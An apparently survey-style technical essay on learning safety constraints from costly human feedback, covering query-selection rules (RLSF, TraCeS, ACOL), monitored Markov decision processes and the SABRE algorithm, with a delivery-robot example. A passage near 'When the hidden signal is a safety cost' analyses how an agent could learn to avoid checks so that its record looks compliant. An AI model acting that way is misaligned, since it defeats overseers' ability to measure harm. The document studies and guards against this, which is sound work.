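All the models in an ensemble can still make the same mistake. If none of the five was trained on a violation, they may all predict that everything is safe, and their random starting points don't guarantee that they will disagree about dangerous behaviour. Chirra and colleagues rejected ensembles for a more practical reason, the resources needed to train several networks, and did not test one.

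### Counting what the evaluator has already seen

RLSF instead ignores the model's confidence and keeps a record of the states that the evaluator has judged. Its novelty rule works as follows.

1. The algorithm converts each state $s$ into a short code, $h(s)=\mathrm{sign}(Gs)$, where $G$ is a matrix of random numbers fixed at the start. The code is a string of plus and minus signs, and similar states tend to share one.
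2. It looks up how often that code has occurred in trajectories the evaluator has judged. A state with a count of zero is novel.
3. It shows the evaluator every trajectory with at least $e$ novel states.
4. It adds the codes from those trajectories to the record. When no new trajectory contains enough novel states, the questions stop.

A longer code distinguishes states more finely, which leads to more questions for the evaluator. For example, two states whose vectors point 9 degrees apart get the same sign in each position with probability 0.95, so their codes match with probability 0.6 if the code has 10 signs and 0.36 if it has 20.

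This rule measures a lack of data, so it still works when a model is confidently wrong about something new. Chirra and colleagues found that their cost model was less accurate on novel trajectories than on familiar ones. But novelty doesn't measure danger, so the robot may use many labels on new streets that are safe.

The rule can also stop too early. A state counts as familiar after one appearance, even if the evaluator gave a single verdict on a 1,000-step ride and that verdict revealed almost nothing about the state. The rule also ignores actions, because including them made performance worse. If the robot has always braked at a crossing and now accelerates there, the crossing still counts as familiar, and the rule responds only if accelerating leads to unfamiliar states.

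Chirra and colleagues compared novelty sampling with random and entropy-based selection. The two alternatives made either a fixed number of queries per round or a number that shrank over time. Novelty sampling did best, entropy did better than random selection, and shrinking schedules did better than fixed ones. Novelty sampling made about 1,950 queries, against a limit of 2,000 for each alternative, so the test shows that it made better use of a similar number of labels rather than needing far fewer. On a second task, the figures were about 3,600 and 4,000. Each comparison averaged only three runs.

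Part of the benefit may come from collecting more labels early in training, when the policy is changing fastest. RLSF does this automatically because novelty falls as training proceeds. However, the designer cannot know in advance how many labels RLSF will collect.

None of these rules can select behaviour that the policy never produces. Chirra and colleagues describe a resulting feedback loop in which the evaluator can correct the cost model when it underestimates a danger, because the policy runs into it, but not when it overestimates one, because the policy stays away. They suggest that this loop, together with the model forgetting what the discarded labels showed, made policies overly cautious when the algorithm kept only about two rounds of past feedback.

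### The relative spread of predicted cost

TraCeS takes its measure of uncertainty from the cost model's own output. At each step, the network gives the parameters of a log-normal distribution, and the algorithm samples the surrogate cost $\tilde c_t$ from it. Low and colleagues score each trajectory $\tau$ by the coefficient of variation of its total cost, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

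$$\mathrm{CV}(\tau)=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t \mathrm{Var}[\tilde c_t]}}{\sum_t \mathbb{E}[\tilde c_t]}$$

The variances add because the sampling noise is independent from step to step. The evaluator judges the highest-scoring trajectories above a cut-off. The model retrains once at least 20 new trajectories have accumulated.

Dividing by the mean can give higher scores to rides that are less likely to be violations. A ride with a predicted total cost of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.04 scores 1, while one with a predicted total cost of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3 scores 0.43. The rule therefore ranks the first ride higher, although it has only about a 4 per cent chance of being a violation and the second has about an even chance ($e^{-0.7}\approx 0.5$). This may uncover violations in rides that look safe, but it may also use labels on rides that are safe.

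The rule also gives higher scores to rides whose cost is concentrated in a few steps. If the standard deviation at each step is proportional to the mean, a ride with all its cost in one step scores about 32 times as high as one with the same cost spread evenly over 1,000 steps. That should help with brief violations such as collisions.

Low and colleagues say that their score measures dispersion and is not an ensemble-style estimate of what the model has yet to learn. The model learns to output this spread, so it need not be large for unfamiliar behaviour. A model trained without any violations can predict a small cost with a small spread for one.

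Low and colleagues compared the coefficient-of-variation rule with random selection on 12 tasks, with 1,000 labelled trajectories for each method and a cost limit of 25. The rule met the limit on all 12 tasks, and random selection met it on ten. Random selection exceeded the limit on Hopper, where its mean cost was 31.1 against 18.0 for the rule, and on BallRun, where it was 30.8 against 24.3. The Hopper result is less certain because the cost of random selection varied widely between runs there. The rule also earned more reward on ten tasks, mostly by small margins, but had the higher cost on five.

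Random selection was a strong competitor in these tests, probably because the cost model had already trained on labelled data, each new trajectory had many checkpoint labels, and the agents incurred costs often. How trajectories are selected should matter much more when harm is so rare that a random sample may contain none, but these experiments don't test that case.

### Label counts on the same tasks

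Low and colleagues also counted the trajectories that the evaluator judged during policy training. The table gives averages over eight runs for the eight tasks on which they ran all three methods.

| Task | RLSF | Separate cost and threshold | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 3,244 | 12,000 | 5,830 |
| PointCircle2 | 3,422 | 12,000 | 5,465 |
| CarCircle1 | 7,479 | 12,000 | 4,005 |
| CarCircle2 | 7,601 | 12,000 | 4,341 |
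| Ant | 9,036 | 6,000 | 4,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,349 | 6,000 | 2,749 |
| Hopper | 6,690 | 6,000 | 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 15,227 | 6,000 | 5,735 |

TraCeS used fewer labelled trajectories than RLSF on six tasks and more on both PointCircle tasks. Compared with the baseline that has a separate cost and threshold, it used only slightly fewer on Walker2d and more on two of the four other tasks, AntRun and CarRun.

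Low and colleagues capped TraCeS at 3,000 trajectories on the PointCircle tasks, slightly fewer than RLSF used, and it still met the cost limit. But RLSF earned at least as much reward on these tasks and had much lower mean costs, 1.6 and 2.6 against 15.5 and 22.2 for TraCeS. TraCeS's advantage in label efficiency therefore depends on the task.

The number of trajectories RLSF sends to the evaluator also depends heavily on the set-up. In their own experiments, Chirra and colleagues needed about 4,200 trajectories for Walker2d rather than 15,227, and about 1,900 for Hopper rather than 6,690. A rule without a fixed budget produces more queries whenever training lasts longer or the policy explores more widely.

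TraCeS can sometimes use far fewer labelled trajectories with little loss of reward. On CarRun, it earned a reward of 568 with 8,832 labelled trajectories and 566 with 1,000. On Walker2d, however, cutting the number from 5,735 to 1,000 reduced the reward from 2,211 to 1,657. A designer cannot tell from the coefficient of variation alone whether using fewer labels would lower the reward, so a cut-off based on it is a poor guide to when to stop labelling.

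The number of trajectories is also only a rough measure of the evaluator's work. The TraCeS figures don't include the labelled data used before policy training. Each trajectory also needed checkpoint labels, although a rater could supply them all by marking when the trajectory first became unacceptable. At two minutes per trajectory, the 5,735 for Walker2d would take about 190 hours. Labelling every step takes far longer. In one of the Goal tasks, Chirra and colleagues' evaluator judged 7,892 trajectories of 1,000 steps each, or about 7.9 million steps. At three seconds per step, a person would need around 6,600 hours.

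### Labels that could change the decision

All the rules so far ignore reward. A label can reveal a lot about the constraint and still be useless if the robot would never choose the labelled behaviour. Lindner (2023) argues similarly in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the aim of learning rewards is to find a good policy, not to approximate the whole reward function accurately.

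*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) applies the principle to constraints. The learner chooses from a finite list of options, such as ready-made controllers for a car. Each option has a feature vector $x$. The learner knows the reward, $\theta^\top x$, but not the constraint weights $\phi$. An option is safe if $\phi^\top x\le 0$, and querying an option returns $\phi^\top x$ plus noise. The learner may test unsafe options because testing happens in simulation, but its final choice must be safe.

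Their algorithm, adaptive constraint learning (ACOL), keeps a confidence interval for the constraint value of each option. Here is how it would treat four controllers for the delivery robot.

| Controller | Reward | Constraint value lies between | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 and 0.9 | Unsafe |
| B | 9 | −0.1 and 0.6 | Possibly the best |
| C | 8 | −0.5 and −0.1 | Safe |
| D | 6 | −0.8 and 0.9 | Uncertain, but worse than C |

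A rule based on uncertainty alone would pick D, which has the widest interval. But the robot already has a better safe option in C, so learning more about D would not change its choice. ACOL tries to narrow the interval for B only, though it may test another controller that shares features with B if that would be more informative. Unlike the novelty rule, ACOL stops based on the decision itself, once no remaining option is both uncertain and better than the best safe one.

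Lindner and colleagues prove that the difficulty of a problem depends on

$$H=\min_{w}\ \max_{x:\ \theta^\top x\,\ge\,\theta^\top x^*}\ \frac{x^\top V_w^{-1}x}{(\phi^\top x)^2},\qquad V_w=\sum_x w(x)\,x x^\top$$

where $x^*$ is the best safe option and $w(x)$ is the share of queries spent on option $x$. The numerator measures how uncertain the learner remains about an option, and the denominator is the squared distance of that option from the safety boundary. The maximum covers only options with at least as much reward as the best safe one, so D's uncertainty does not count.

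For $m$ features, $H$ is at most $m/C^2$, where $C$ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest option. Halving that distance can therefore quadruple the number of queries. To be right with probability at least $1-\delta$ on a list of $K$ options, ACOL needs at most

$$N\le 8\log\!\Big(\frac{K k^2}{\delta^2}\Big)(1+\varepsilon)\,k\,\bar H+k,\qquad k=\lceil-\log_2 C\rceil$$

queries. $\bar H$ is the same quantity as $H$ with the maximum taken over every option, and $\varepsilon$ allows for rounding the shares to whole numbers of queries. With ten features, 100 options, $C=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the worst case is about 428,000 queries. The corresponding lower bound, which no algorithm can beat in the hardest case, is about 4,200. The two bounds grow in the same way up to logarithmic factors, but the constants leave a wide gap.

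In synthetic problems, adding irrelevant features increased the number of queries for random selection and for a rule that reduced uncertainty evenly across all options, but not for ACOL. ACOL came close to an ideal learner that knew the true constraint when planning its queries.

The driving experiment was closer to a real application. The reward favoured a target speed, and the constraint covered rules such as usually staying in lane and keeping a distance from other cars. Each query about a controller returned a yes or no, with a probability set by the controller's constraint value. ACOL needed fewer queries than any other method with a guarantee, but it still needed about 100,000. If each query meant watching a two-minute drive, a person would need more than 3,300 hours to answer them all.

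Ten answers were enough to locate the speed boundary because each was certain. Near a probabilistic boundary, the answers are almost coin flips, and distinguishing an acceptance rate of 45 per cent from a required 50 per cent takes nearly 400 answers about the same controller. The theoretical confidence intervals are also much wider than necessary. When Lindner and colleagues narrowed them by hand in a simpler version of the algorithm, about 1,000 queries were enough. That version found the correct controller every time unless they made the intervals too narrow. However, it no longer had a useful guarantee, and a designer facing a new problem would not know how far to narrow the intervals.

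ACOL doesn't transfer directly to training a neural-network policy, where there is no finite list of options and the constraint may be far from linear. RLSF and TraCeS get part of the same benefit indirectly. They select from the behaviour of a policy that is already being trained to maximise reward, so the evaluator is seldom asked to label behaviour that is both strange and unrewarding.

Ignoring irrelevant options has a drawback when the task changes, because a constraint learned through ACOL is accurate mainly where the original reward made accuracy useful. If B turns out to be unsafe and a new speed limit later cuts C's reward to 5, the robot's best remaining candidate is D, but none of the learner's queries were chosen to find out whether D is safe. Lindner and colleagues compared a constraint with a fixed penalty in three driving scenarios, and only the penalty needed retuning when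 the car had to pull over or when other vehicles blocked the road. However, that comparison used the true constraint rather than a learned one.

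## How should an agent act when every safety check has a price?

The selection rules in the last section apply to recorded rides, so the evaluator can wait until the driving is over. Other measurements are available only if the robot requests them during the ride. Suppose the delivery robot can call a remote operator, who looks at the route ahead through the robot's camera and judges whether it is safe. Each call costs money, so the robot has to decide as it drives whether a call is worth the price.

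### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a shortcut adds 1 to the robot's reward on every trip but is unsafe with probability 0.2. The company forbids the robot to use it unchecked. A check costs 3 and settles the question for good. The check permits the shortcut with probability 0.8, and the robot then gains 1 on each of its $n$ remaining trips, so the check pays if

$$0.8\,n>3$$

The expected gain is 2.4 over three trips and 3.2 over four, so checking is worthwhile only if the robot will make at least four trips. If it checks at all, it should do so before the first trip, because it loses an expected 0.8 on every trip it takes by the slow route.

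The check has value only because the robot is prohibited from using the shortcut unchecked. Without this rule, the robot would collect the extra reward whether or not the shortcut was safe, and no answer from the operator could increase that reward.

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule that an ideal agent buys an observation when the observation's expected value exceeds its price. That value is hard to compute because a single observation often doesn't change the agent's decision. Suppose the operator passes every safe shortcut but also half of the unsafe ones, and the company permits the shortcut once the probability of danger is below 10 per cent. One pass lowers that probability only from 20 to 11 per cent, so an agent that valued checks one at a time would never buy any. Two independent passes lower it to 5.9 per cent. The robot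 needs the second check only if the first is a pass, so the plan costs $3+0.9\times 3=5.7$ on average. The plan has a 0.85 probability of getting the shortcut permitted and, on average, recovers its cost by the seventh trip.

### Why ordinary learners stop asking

Krueger and colleagues call this kind of problem active reinforcement learning. As Schulze and Evans (2018) define it in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, the agent makes one extra choice at each step. It sets $i_t=1$ to pay a price $\kappa$ and see the reward of its action, or $i_t=0$ to save the money and see nothing. Its total return is

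$$\sum_t \big[r(s_t,a_t)-\kappa\, i_t\big]$$

Unseen rewards count in full, so looking away doesn't undo a bad action.

Standard learning methods fail on this problem. The same action is always worth $\kappa$ less with a query than without one, so an agent that learns the value of each choice learns never to query. Optimistic exploration also fails, because the agent plans as if its most hopeful guesses about the rewards were true, which leaves it no reason to query. Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of rewards at random and plans as if it were correct, so it never queries either.

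A price per observation also increases the loss from learning which of two similar options is better. If two routes differ in reward by 0.1, telling them apart takes on the order of $1/0.1^2=100$ observations. When observations are free, each trial of the worse route loses 0.1, for a total of about 10. At a price of 1 per observation, the total is about 100. Krueger and colleagues note that the worst-case loss over $n$ rounds grows as $n^{2/3}$ with a query price and as $n^{1/2}$ without one. Ignoring constants, the loss over 10,000 rounds is about 464 with a price and 100 without one.

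For repeated choices with no changing state, the best strategy is to query for a while and then stop for good, because an agent that declines to query learns nothing and has less time left to use an answer in the next round. Krueger and colleagues propose a stopping rule based on this. The agent estimates how many observations it would take to change its mind about the best option, and it keeps querying while the total price of those observations is below a set multiple of the expected loss from committing now. In tests with prices of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but its performance depended less on the price.

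Schulze and Evans instead have the agent simulate possible futures, including what it would learn from a query and how it would use the answer. An existing planner, BAMCP, hardly ever queried, because its simulated agents didn't exploit what they learned, so the answers seemed to have no value. The improved version, BAMCP++, trains the simulated agents as they go. Across 25 random tasks with five states each, it scored an average of 60.2, against 55.7 for a simple rule that queries each action the first $N$ times. But on a ten-state task with 50 episodes, it scored 32.9 against the simple rule's 42.9, because it could simulate only a small fraction of the possible futures. Schulze and Evans add that their tasks suited the simple rule, since the rewards were about equally noisy everywhere.

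### Signals that exist but go unseen

In active reinforcement learning, payment always buys an answer. A real operator may be busy, though, and part of the route may have no phone signal. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, model such cases with a second process, the monitor, which runs alongside the environment. It has its own state, actions and reward:

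- The monitor state describes the means of observation, such as whether the operator is on duty.
- A monitor action tries to obtain an observation, for example by calling the operator.
- The monitor reward is the price or benefit of doing so, such as −0.2 per call.

The environment produces a reward at every step, and the monitor determines whether the agent sees it or gets a blank. The agent's goal is to maximise the sum of both kinds of reward, including those it doesn't see. Parisi and colleagues give the example of a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. Nobody reprimands it, but the spill is just as undesirable, so under this objective the robot gains nothing by avoiding the owner or breaking a sensor. Whether a learning algorithm behaves this way depends on how it treats the blanks.

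### Why optimism gets stuck

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates the problem with a corridor that has a small coin near the start and a large coin at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which incurs a penalty. An optimistic agent begins with the same high estimate for both coins. If rewards were always visible, it would take the near coin, see the small reward, lower its estimate and try the far one. Here it takes the near coin but doesn't see the reward, so it keeps its high estimate and takes the same coin every time. It never presses the button, because it already expects the maximum reward without the penalty.

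The proposed solution is to explore without relying on reward estimates. The algorithm counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state, including monitor actions such as pressing the button. At step $t$, it finds the least-tried combination, with count $N$, and heads for it if $(\log t)/N$ exceeds a cut-off. With a cut-off of 1, the agent would seek out any combination it had tried fewer than seven times by step 1,000, and fewer than 14 times by step 1,000,000. Exploration therefore never ends, but it takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time.

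Parisi and colleagues tested six exploration methods on small simulated tasks with several kinds of monitor. Some monitors hid rewards at random, while others charged 0.2 for an observation or required a correct sequence of paid actions. Only the new method found the best policy in the vast majority of its 100 runs for every combination of task and monitor. In all these tasks, the best policy was to stop paying for observations once the agent had learned enough.

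### Assuming the worst about what stays hidden

The guarantee for this method holds only if the agent can observe each reward in at least some circumstances. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) drops that requirement. If some rewards are never observable, the agent can't tell apart tasks that differ only in those rewards, so it may never know which policy is best. The agent instead seeks the policy that would do best if every unobservable reward were as low as possible. For example, it chooses a path to gold bars over a path whose unobservable outcome might be a treasure chest or a snake.

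Their algorithm starts from a common form of optimism, which adds a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N}$ to each estimated reward, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has observed that reward. If the agent can never observe an action's reward, the bonus never shrinks and the agent keeps returning to that action. The algorithm therefore assigns an action the lowest possible reward until the agent first observes its actual reward.

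On its own, this rule would also make the agent avoid rewards that are merely hard to observe. The algorithm therefore sets aside some episodes in which the agent seeks out actions whose rewards it has never seen, giving priority to rewards it may still be able to observe. After $N$ failed attempts to observe a reward, the upper estimate of the chance of success is $1-e^{-b/N}$, where $b$ is a constant. With $b=3$, this estimate is 63 per cent after three failures, 10 per cent after 30 and 1 per cent after 300. In the experiments, the number of observation episodes grew only logarithmically.

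Kazemipour and colleagues prove a bound on learning time that is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero chance of observing a reward. A monitor that works 5 per cent of the time can make the bound 20 times as large as one that always works.

They tested the algorithm on a grid with a treasure chest worth 1, gold worth 0.1, and cells with an unobservable reward of −10. In 30 runs, the agent learned to avoid the hidden cells and reach the treasure, even with a monitor that worked 5 per cent of the time. Giving the agent an accurate description of the monitor in advance cut the learning time by 30 per cent. The earlier method kept entering the hidden cells because it never revised its random initial estimates about them. Across 48 other benchmarks, the new algorithm did better in 43 and about equally well in five.

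In the grid, however, the hidden cells had the worst possible reward, so a pessimistic agent was bound to be right about them. The test can't show how much the agent loses by being pessimistic when hidden places are harmless. For example, if the operator could never see one street, a pessimistic delivery robot might never serve the customers who live there.

### Guessing about places nobody watches

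A neural network can instead apply what it learned in monitored places to similar unmonitored ones. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) tests this with a simulated plant-watering robot. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one. In one version, it gives up 0.2 each time it queries the reward for a step. An agent with a learned reward model soon stopped querying and kept watering correctly. An agent that treated unseen rewards as zero queried at every step, because by its calculation watering a dry plant earned $1-0.2=0.8$ with a query and nothing without one.

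In another version, the agent saw rewards only in the left half of the room, and it learned to water plants properly in both halves. But when the unmonitored half also contained cacti, which should not be watered, the agent watered them about as often as the ordinary plants. The cacti had a different code in the agent's observations, but it had never seen a reward that showed the difference mattered. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralisation and add a formal definition of it in their 2026 journal version.

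To make the agent more cautious, they trained an ensemble of 500 reward models. The algorithm repeatedly drew ten of them and improved the policy against either the average of the five most pessimistic or the single most pessimistic. With a single reward model, the robot watered one type of unfamiliar plant about four times per episode. The cautious policies cut this to about a fifth but didn't eliminate it, and they watered familiar plants slightly more often. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the estimate of four waterings has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.8 to 8.

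### When the hidden signal is a safety cost

All of these models concern hidden rewards. If the hidden signal is the cost in a CMDP, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \big(r_t-\kappa\, i_t\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d$$

The safety cost $c_t$ counts whether or not the agent checks it. The designer should subtract the price of checking from the reward. If the designer added it to the safety cost instead, the robot could offset a collision by calling the operator less often.

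Treating unobserved safety costs as zero has the opposite effect to treating unobserved rewards as zero. The plant-watering robot chose to observe every time, despite the charge, because its successes counted only when it observed them. With a safety cost, violations would count only when somebody observed them, so the agent would learn to avoid even free checks, and its record would look compliant.

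Leaving out the blanks is not enough either, because the agent influences which rides the operator checks. Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 rides and its average cost must be at most 1.

| Rides | Number | Cost per ride | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet streets | 80 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Market | 20 | 9 | 5% |

The true average cost is 2, twice the limit. The operator checks 40 quiet rides and one market ride and records a total cost of 19. If unchecked rides count as zero, the average is 0.19. The average over only the 41 checked rides is 0.46, still less than half the limit.

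The company can correct for this by dividing each recorded cost by the chance that the operator would check that kind of ride. The quiet rides then contribute $10/0.5=20$ and the market ride $9/0.05=180$, which gives the true average of 2. But this correction is accurate only on average. If the operator checks each market ride independently with probability 0.05, there is a 36 per cent chance of checking none of them, and the estimate falls to about 0.2. The correction also works only if every kind of ride has some chance of being checked, so the company should set a minimum checking rate that the robot can't lower.

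A constraint also changes which checks are worth making. Schulze and Evans point out that when only reward matters, the agent should never query a step that every route includes, because its reward can't affect which route is best. With a constraint, the cost of such a step can determine which routes are allowed. Suppose two routes have known costs of 0.3 and 0.5 after the robot leaves the depot, and the limit is 1. If the depot gate adds 0.6 to both, the second route breaks the limit, and the robot can't know this without checking the gate.

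The argument for eventually stopping checks assumes that the world stays the same. Suppose that every night there is a 1 per cent chance that roadworks make the shortcut unsafe, and that the company allows the robot to use it only while the probability of danger is at most 5 per cent. If the robot makes one trip a day, a clean check allows six trips, which earn 6 in total, and the check costs 3. If the nightly chance is 3 per cent, a clean check allows only two trips, which earn 2, so the robot should abandon the shortcut.

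It also matters whether the check comes before or after the action. In the break-even example, the operator looks at the shortcut before the robot enters it. In active reinforcement learning and monitored decision processes, the agent sees an action's reward only after taking the action. To check the shortcut this way, the robot would have to drive it, with a 20 per cent chance of a violation. The two exploration algorithms would increase the danger, because they deliberately send the agent to rarely tried actions and places with unseen outcomes.

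### Constraints and paid observations

Studies of constrained reinforcement learning with limited information often hide the state from the agent rather than the cost. In a grid task from *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026), an agent that could see its position earned a reward of 4.162 within the cost limit. With noisy observations, the approximately optimal policy earned 3.426, which is 18 per cent less, and tended to keep to the edge of the grid instead of using the central corridor. An agent with noisy observations should therefore give up no more than about 0.74 in reward per episode to learn its exact position.

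A constraint can also limit spending on measurement. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) includes a problem in which an agent queries two servers to learn how busy they are, at prices of 2 and 1, within a total budget. The budget limits what the agent spends on queries but not the harm it does.

In *Markov decision processes with observation costs* (Reisinger and Tam, 2023), an agent that chooses not to observe the state must repeat its last action. This suits medical treatment, where a doctor may not change a prescription without a new test. A delivery robot under the same rule would have to hold its speed and direction between observations, so skipping one would also prevent it from reacting.

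### Cheap sensors and expensive reviews

The agent can also rely on inexpensive estimates and make an accurate measurement now and then. *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a model to approximate an expensive reward calculation and uses active learning to keep it accurate on the states the agent visits. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) train an agent that gradually replaces costly measurements of the state with its own estimates. It learned about as fast as standard methods and earned more reward after measurement costs. Both papers deal with performance, not safety.

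Bayesian optimisation is another option when there are only a few settings to tune. It fits a statistical model to the results of expensive trials and uses the model to choose the next trial. To tune the robot's speed and braking distance, a designer could fit one model to delivery time, which is cheap to measure, and another to safety. The designer would then run safety tests only at settings fast enough to be worth using. ACOL uses much the same approach for a fixed list of controllers.

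When a cheap sensor screens for danger, some of the expensive checks must go to cases that look safe. Suppose the delivery robot has a free proximity sensor that flags 50 of 1,000 rides, and the operator reviews all 50 and finds 40 unsafe. This shows how many of the flags were false alarms, but not how many dangerous rides the sensor missed. If the operator also reviews 19 random unflagged rides and finds one unsafe, the best estimate is that about 50 of the 950 unflagged rides were unsafe, more than the sensor caught. Even if all 19 are safe, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 15 per cent of the unflagged rides were unsafe.

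## Can an agent learn the constraint without ever breaking it?

For some hazards, even one violation during training is unacceptable. To avoid any violation, an agent must start from behaviour known to be safe and extend it only as far as its evidence supports. Bennett and colleagues designed SABRE, mentioned earlier for its low label count, to do this using yes-or-no verdicts from a person between episodes.

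### Acting only where every remaining rule agrees

SABRE requires a known safe policy, which doesn't break the constraint in any state. This policy might be to stand still or hand control to an expert. SABRE also requires a class of candidate safety rules that includes the true rule. Each rule classifies every pair of state and action as safe or unsafe.

From the labels collected so far, the algorithm works out:

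- the version space, which is the set of candidate rules that agree with every label;
- the region of disagreement, where these rules conflict;
- the certified policies, which are the known safe policy and every policy that all rules in the version space classify as safe.

Correct labels never eliminate the true rule, so an action that every remaining rule allows is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

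Suppose the delivery robot chooses its passing speed in steps of half a metre per second, and every candidate rule is a speed limit. The labels in the earlier example left the range between 1 and 3 metres per second undecided. For each of the speeds 1.5, 2 and 2.5, at least one remaining rule allows it and at least one forbids it, so for now the robot passes no faster than 1.

However, the rater can also judge actions that the robot did not take. For example, the robot comes up behind a pedestrian at 1 metre per second and records the scene. After the ride, the rater decides whether passing at 1.5, 2 or 2.5 metres per second would have been safe there. If the rater judges only 1.5 to be safe, the robot may pass at that speed from the next ride on, and it has learned that 2 and 2.5 are unsafe without driving at either speed.

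The rater can judge only states that the robot has visited, because a state may be a camera image and nobody has a list of all possible images in advance. The method also depends on people answering hypothetical questions accurately, which may be harder than judging what happened in a recording.

### Why SABRE needs two loops

A simpler method would pursue the reward, switch to the known safe policy in any uncertain state and ask for labels there. It would never break the constraint either. But the robot would learn only about places its deliveries took it through, so Bennett and colleagues could not bound how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks or how many labels the robot would need.

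They first work out how much reward the remaining uncertainty can cost. If each step earns between 0 and 1, then for any certified policy

$$\text{loss compared with the best safe policy}\ \le\ \text{loss compared with the best certified policy}\;+\;H\,U$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. $U$ is the highest probability, for any truly safe policy, of meeting a state with an uncertain action during an episode. If a ride has 100 steps and $U$ is 0.02, restricting the robot to certified policies costs at most 2 out of a possible 100. SABRE therefore tries to reduce $U$ directly:

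1. It fixes the current set of certified policies.
2. It ignores the task reward and instead gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step in a state where the safety of some action is uncertain. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm searches for the certified policy that earns the most.
3. The agent follows this policy for a batch of episodes. The evaluator then labels every uncertain action in the states it visited.
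4. The algorithm repeats steps 2 and 3 several times, which is the inner loop. It then updates the set of certified policies and returns to step 1, which is the outer loop.
5. After the last pass, the algorithm optimises the task reward over the certified policies.

The robot seeks out scenes where it does not know what is safe, but in them it takes only actions that every remaining rule allows. The designer can keep an ordinary learning algorithm within these limits by adding a filter that replaces any uncertified action with the one the known safe policy would take.

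The outer loop is necessary because newly certified actions lead to new states. The robot has to learn how to cross the first road before it can explore the street beyond. Bennett and colleagues prove that $H$ passes are enough, because each pass extends the robot's knowledge by at least one step of any safe policy. They fix the policies within each pass to make the proof work, and suggest that a better analysis might allow a single loop.

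### How episodes and labels grow

The main theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy. Leaving out constants and minor logarithmic factors, the upper bounds are

$$\text{episodes}\approx \frac{H^4\,d_\Pi\,d_\theta^2\,d_{VC}\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}+H\,d_\Pi\,n_{\text{Alg}}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{H^2},\delta\right)$$

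$$\text{labels}\approx A\,H^2\,d_\Pi\,d_\theta^2\,d_{VC}\,\log(1/\varepsilon)\log(1/\delta)$$

- $A$ is the number of actions. It affects the label count because the evaluator may have to judge every action in a state.
- $d_{VC}$, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class of rules is. It is the largest number of cases that the rules can classify in every possible combination. For speed limits it is 1.
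- $d_\theta$, the disagreement coefficient, measures how much nearly correct rules can still disagree. It is high if the danger lies in a narrow band of speeds that could be anywhere, because each possible band is wrong about only a few speeds but together they leave every speed in doubt.
- $d_\Pi$, the policy-cover dimension, is roughly the number of policies needed to cover all the places that safe policies can reach. In a problem with $S$ separate states, it is at most $S$.
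- $n_{\text{Alg}}$ is the number of episodes that the ordinary learning algorithm needs to optimise one reward to a given accuracy.

The number of labels grows much more slowly than the number of episodes. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the first term in the episode count by ten but only doubles the number of labels. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies that term by 16 and the number of labels by four.

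The second term for episodes can be much larger. For a finite set of states and a standard learning algorithm, Bennett and colleagues calculate a total that grows as $H^8S^4/\varepsilon^2$, so doubling the episode length $H$ multiplies the bound by 256. Actual requirements may be far lower, but the bound is too large to be reassuring for a 1,000-step ride.

### A test with five-step episodes

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small artificial task with four actions, five steps per episode and 21 hidden states. The agent saw numerical features for each action, and every candidate rule classified an action as safe or unsafe by the sign of a weighted sum of its features. The agent could learn the safety rule quickly on a low-reward route or slowly on a high-reward one. The known safe policy led to a dead end with no reward.

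In five runs of 7,000 episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions. Its return was negative while it explored the low-reward route, but ended close to the optimum of 2.8. PPO, the standard algorithm, reached a similar return without a safety constraint, but took many unsafe actions during training.

A person could supply the labels SABRE uses in an afternoon. The 7,000 episodes contain 35,000 steps, so a label rate of 0.2 per cent is about 70 labels if it covers only the actions taken, or 280 if it covers all four actions at each step.

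The absence of violations was expected because the theory guarantees it whenever its assumptions hold. The more informative result is that SABRE found a good policy in a reasonable number of episodes, even though it used PPO, which lacks the performance guarantee the theorem requires. Bennett and colleagues did not run the simpler method, so the test doesn't show how much the two loops help.

### What one wrong label does

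SABRE permanently discards any rule that contradicts even one label. Suppose the true speed limit is between 1.5 and 2 metres per second, and the rater mislabels at most one of the three uncertain speeds.

| Label at 1.5 | Label at 2 | Label at 2.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | All correct: the robot passes at up to 1.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | The robot never passes faster than 1 |
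| Safe | Safe | Unsafe | The robot may pass at 2, a violation every time |
| Safe | Unsafe | Safe | No speed limit fits the labels |

In the third case, the mistake eliminates the true rule. All the remaining rules allow a speed of 2, so that speed is no longer in the region of disagreement and SABRE never queries it again. The algorithm cannot detect the error, even if the robot frightens a pedestrian on every later ride.

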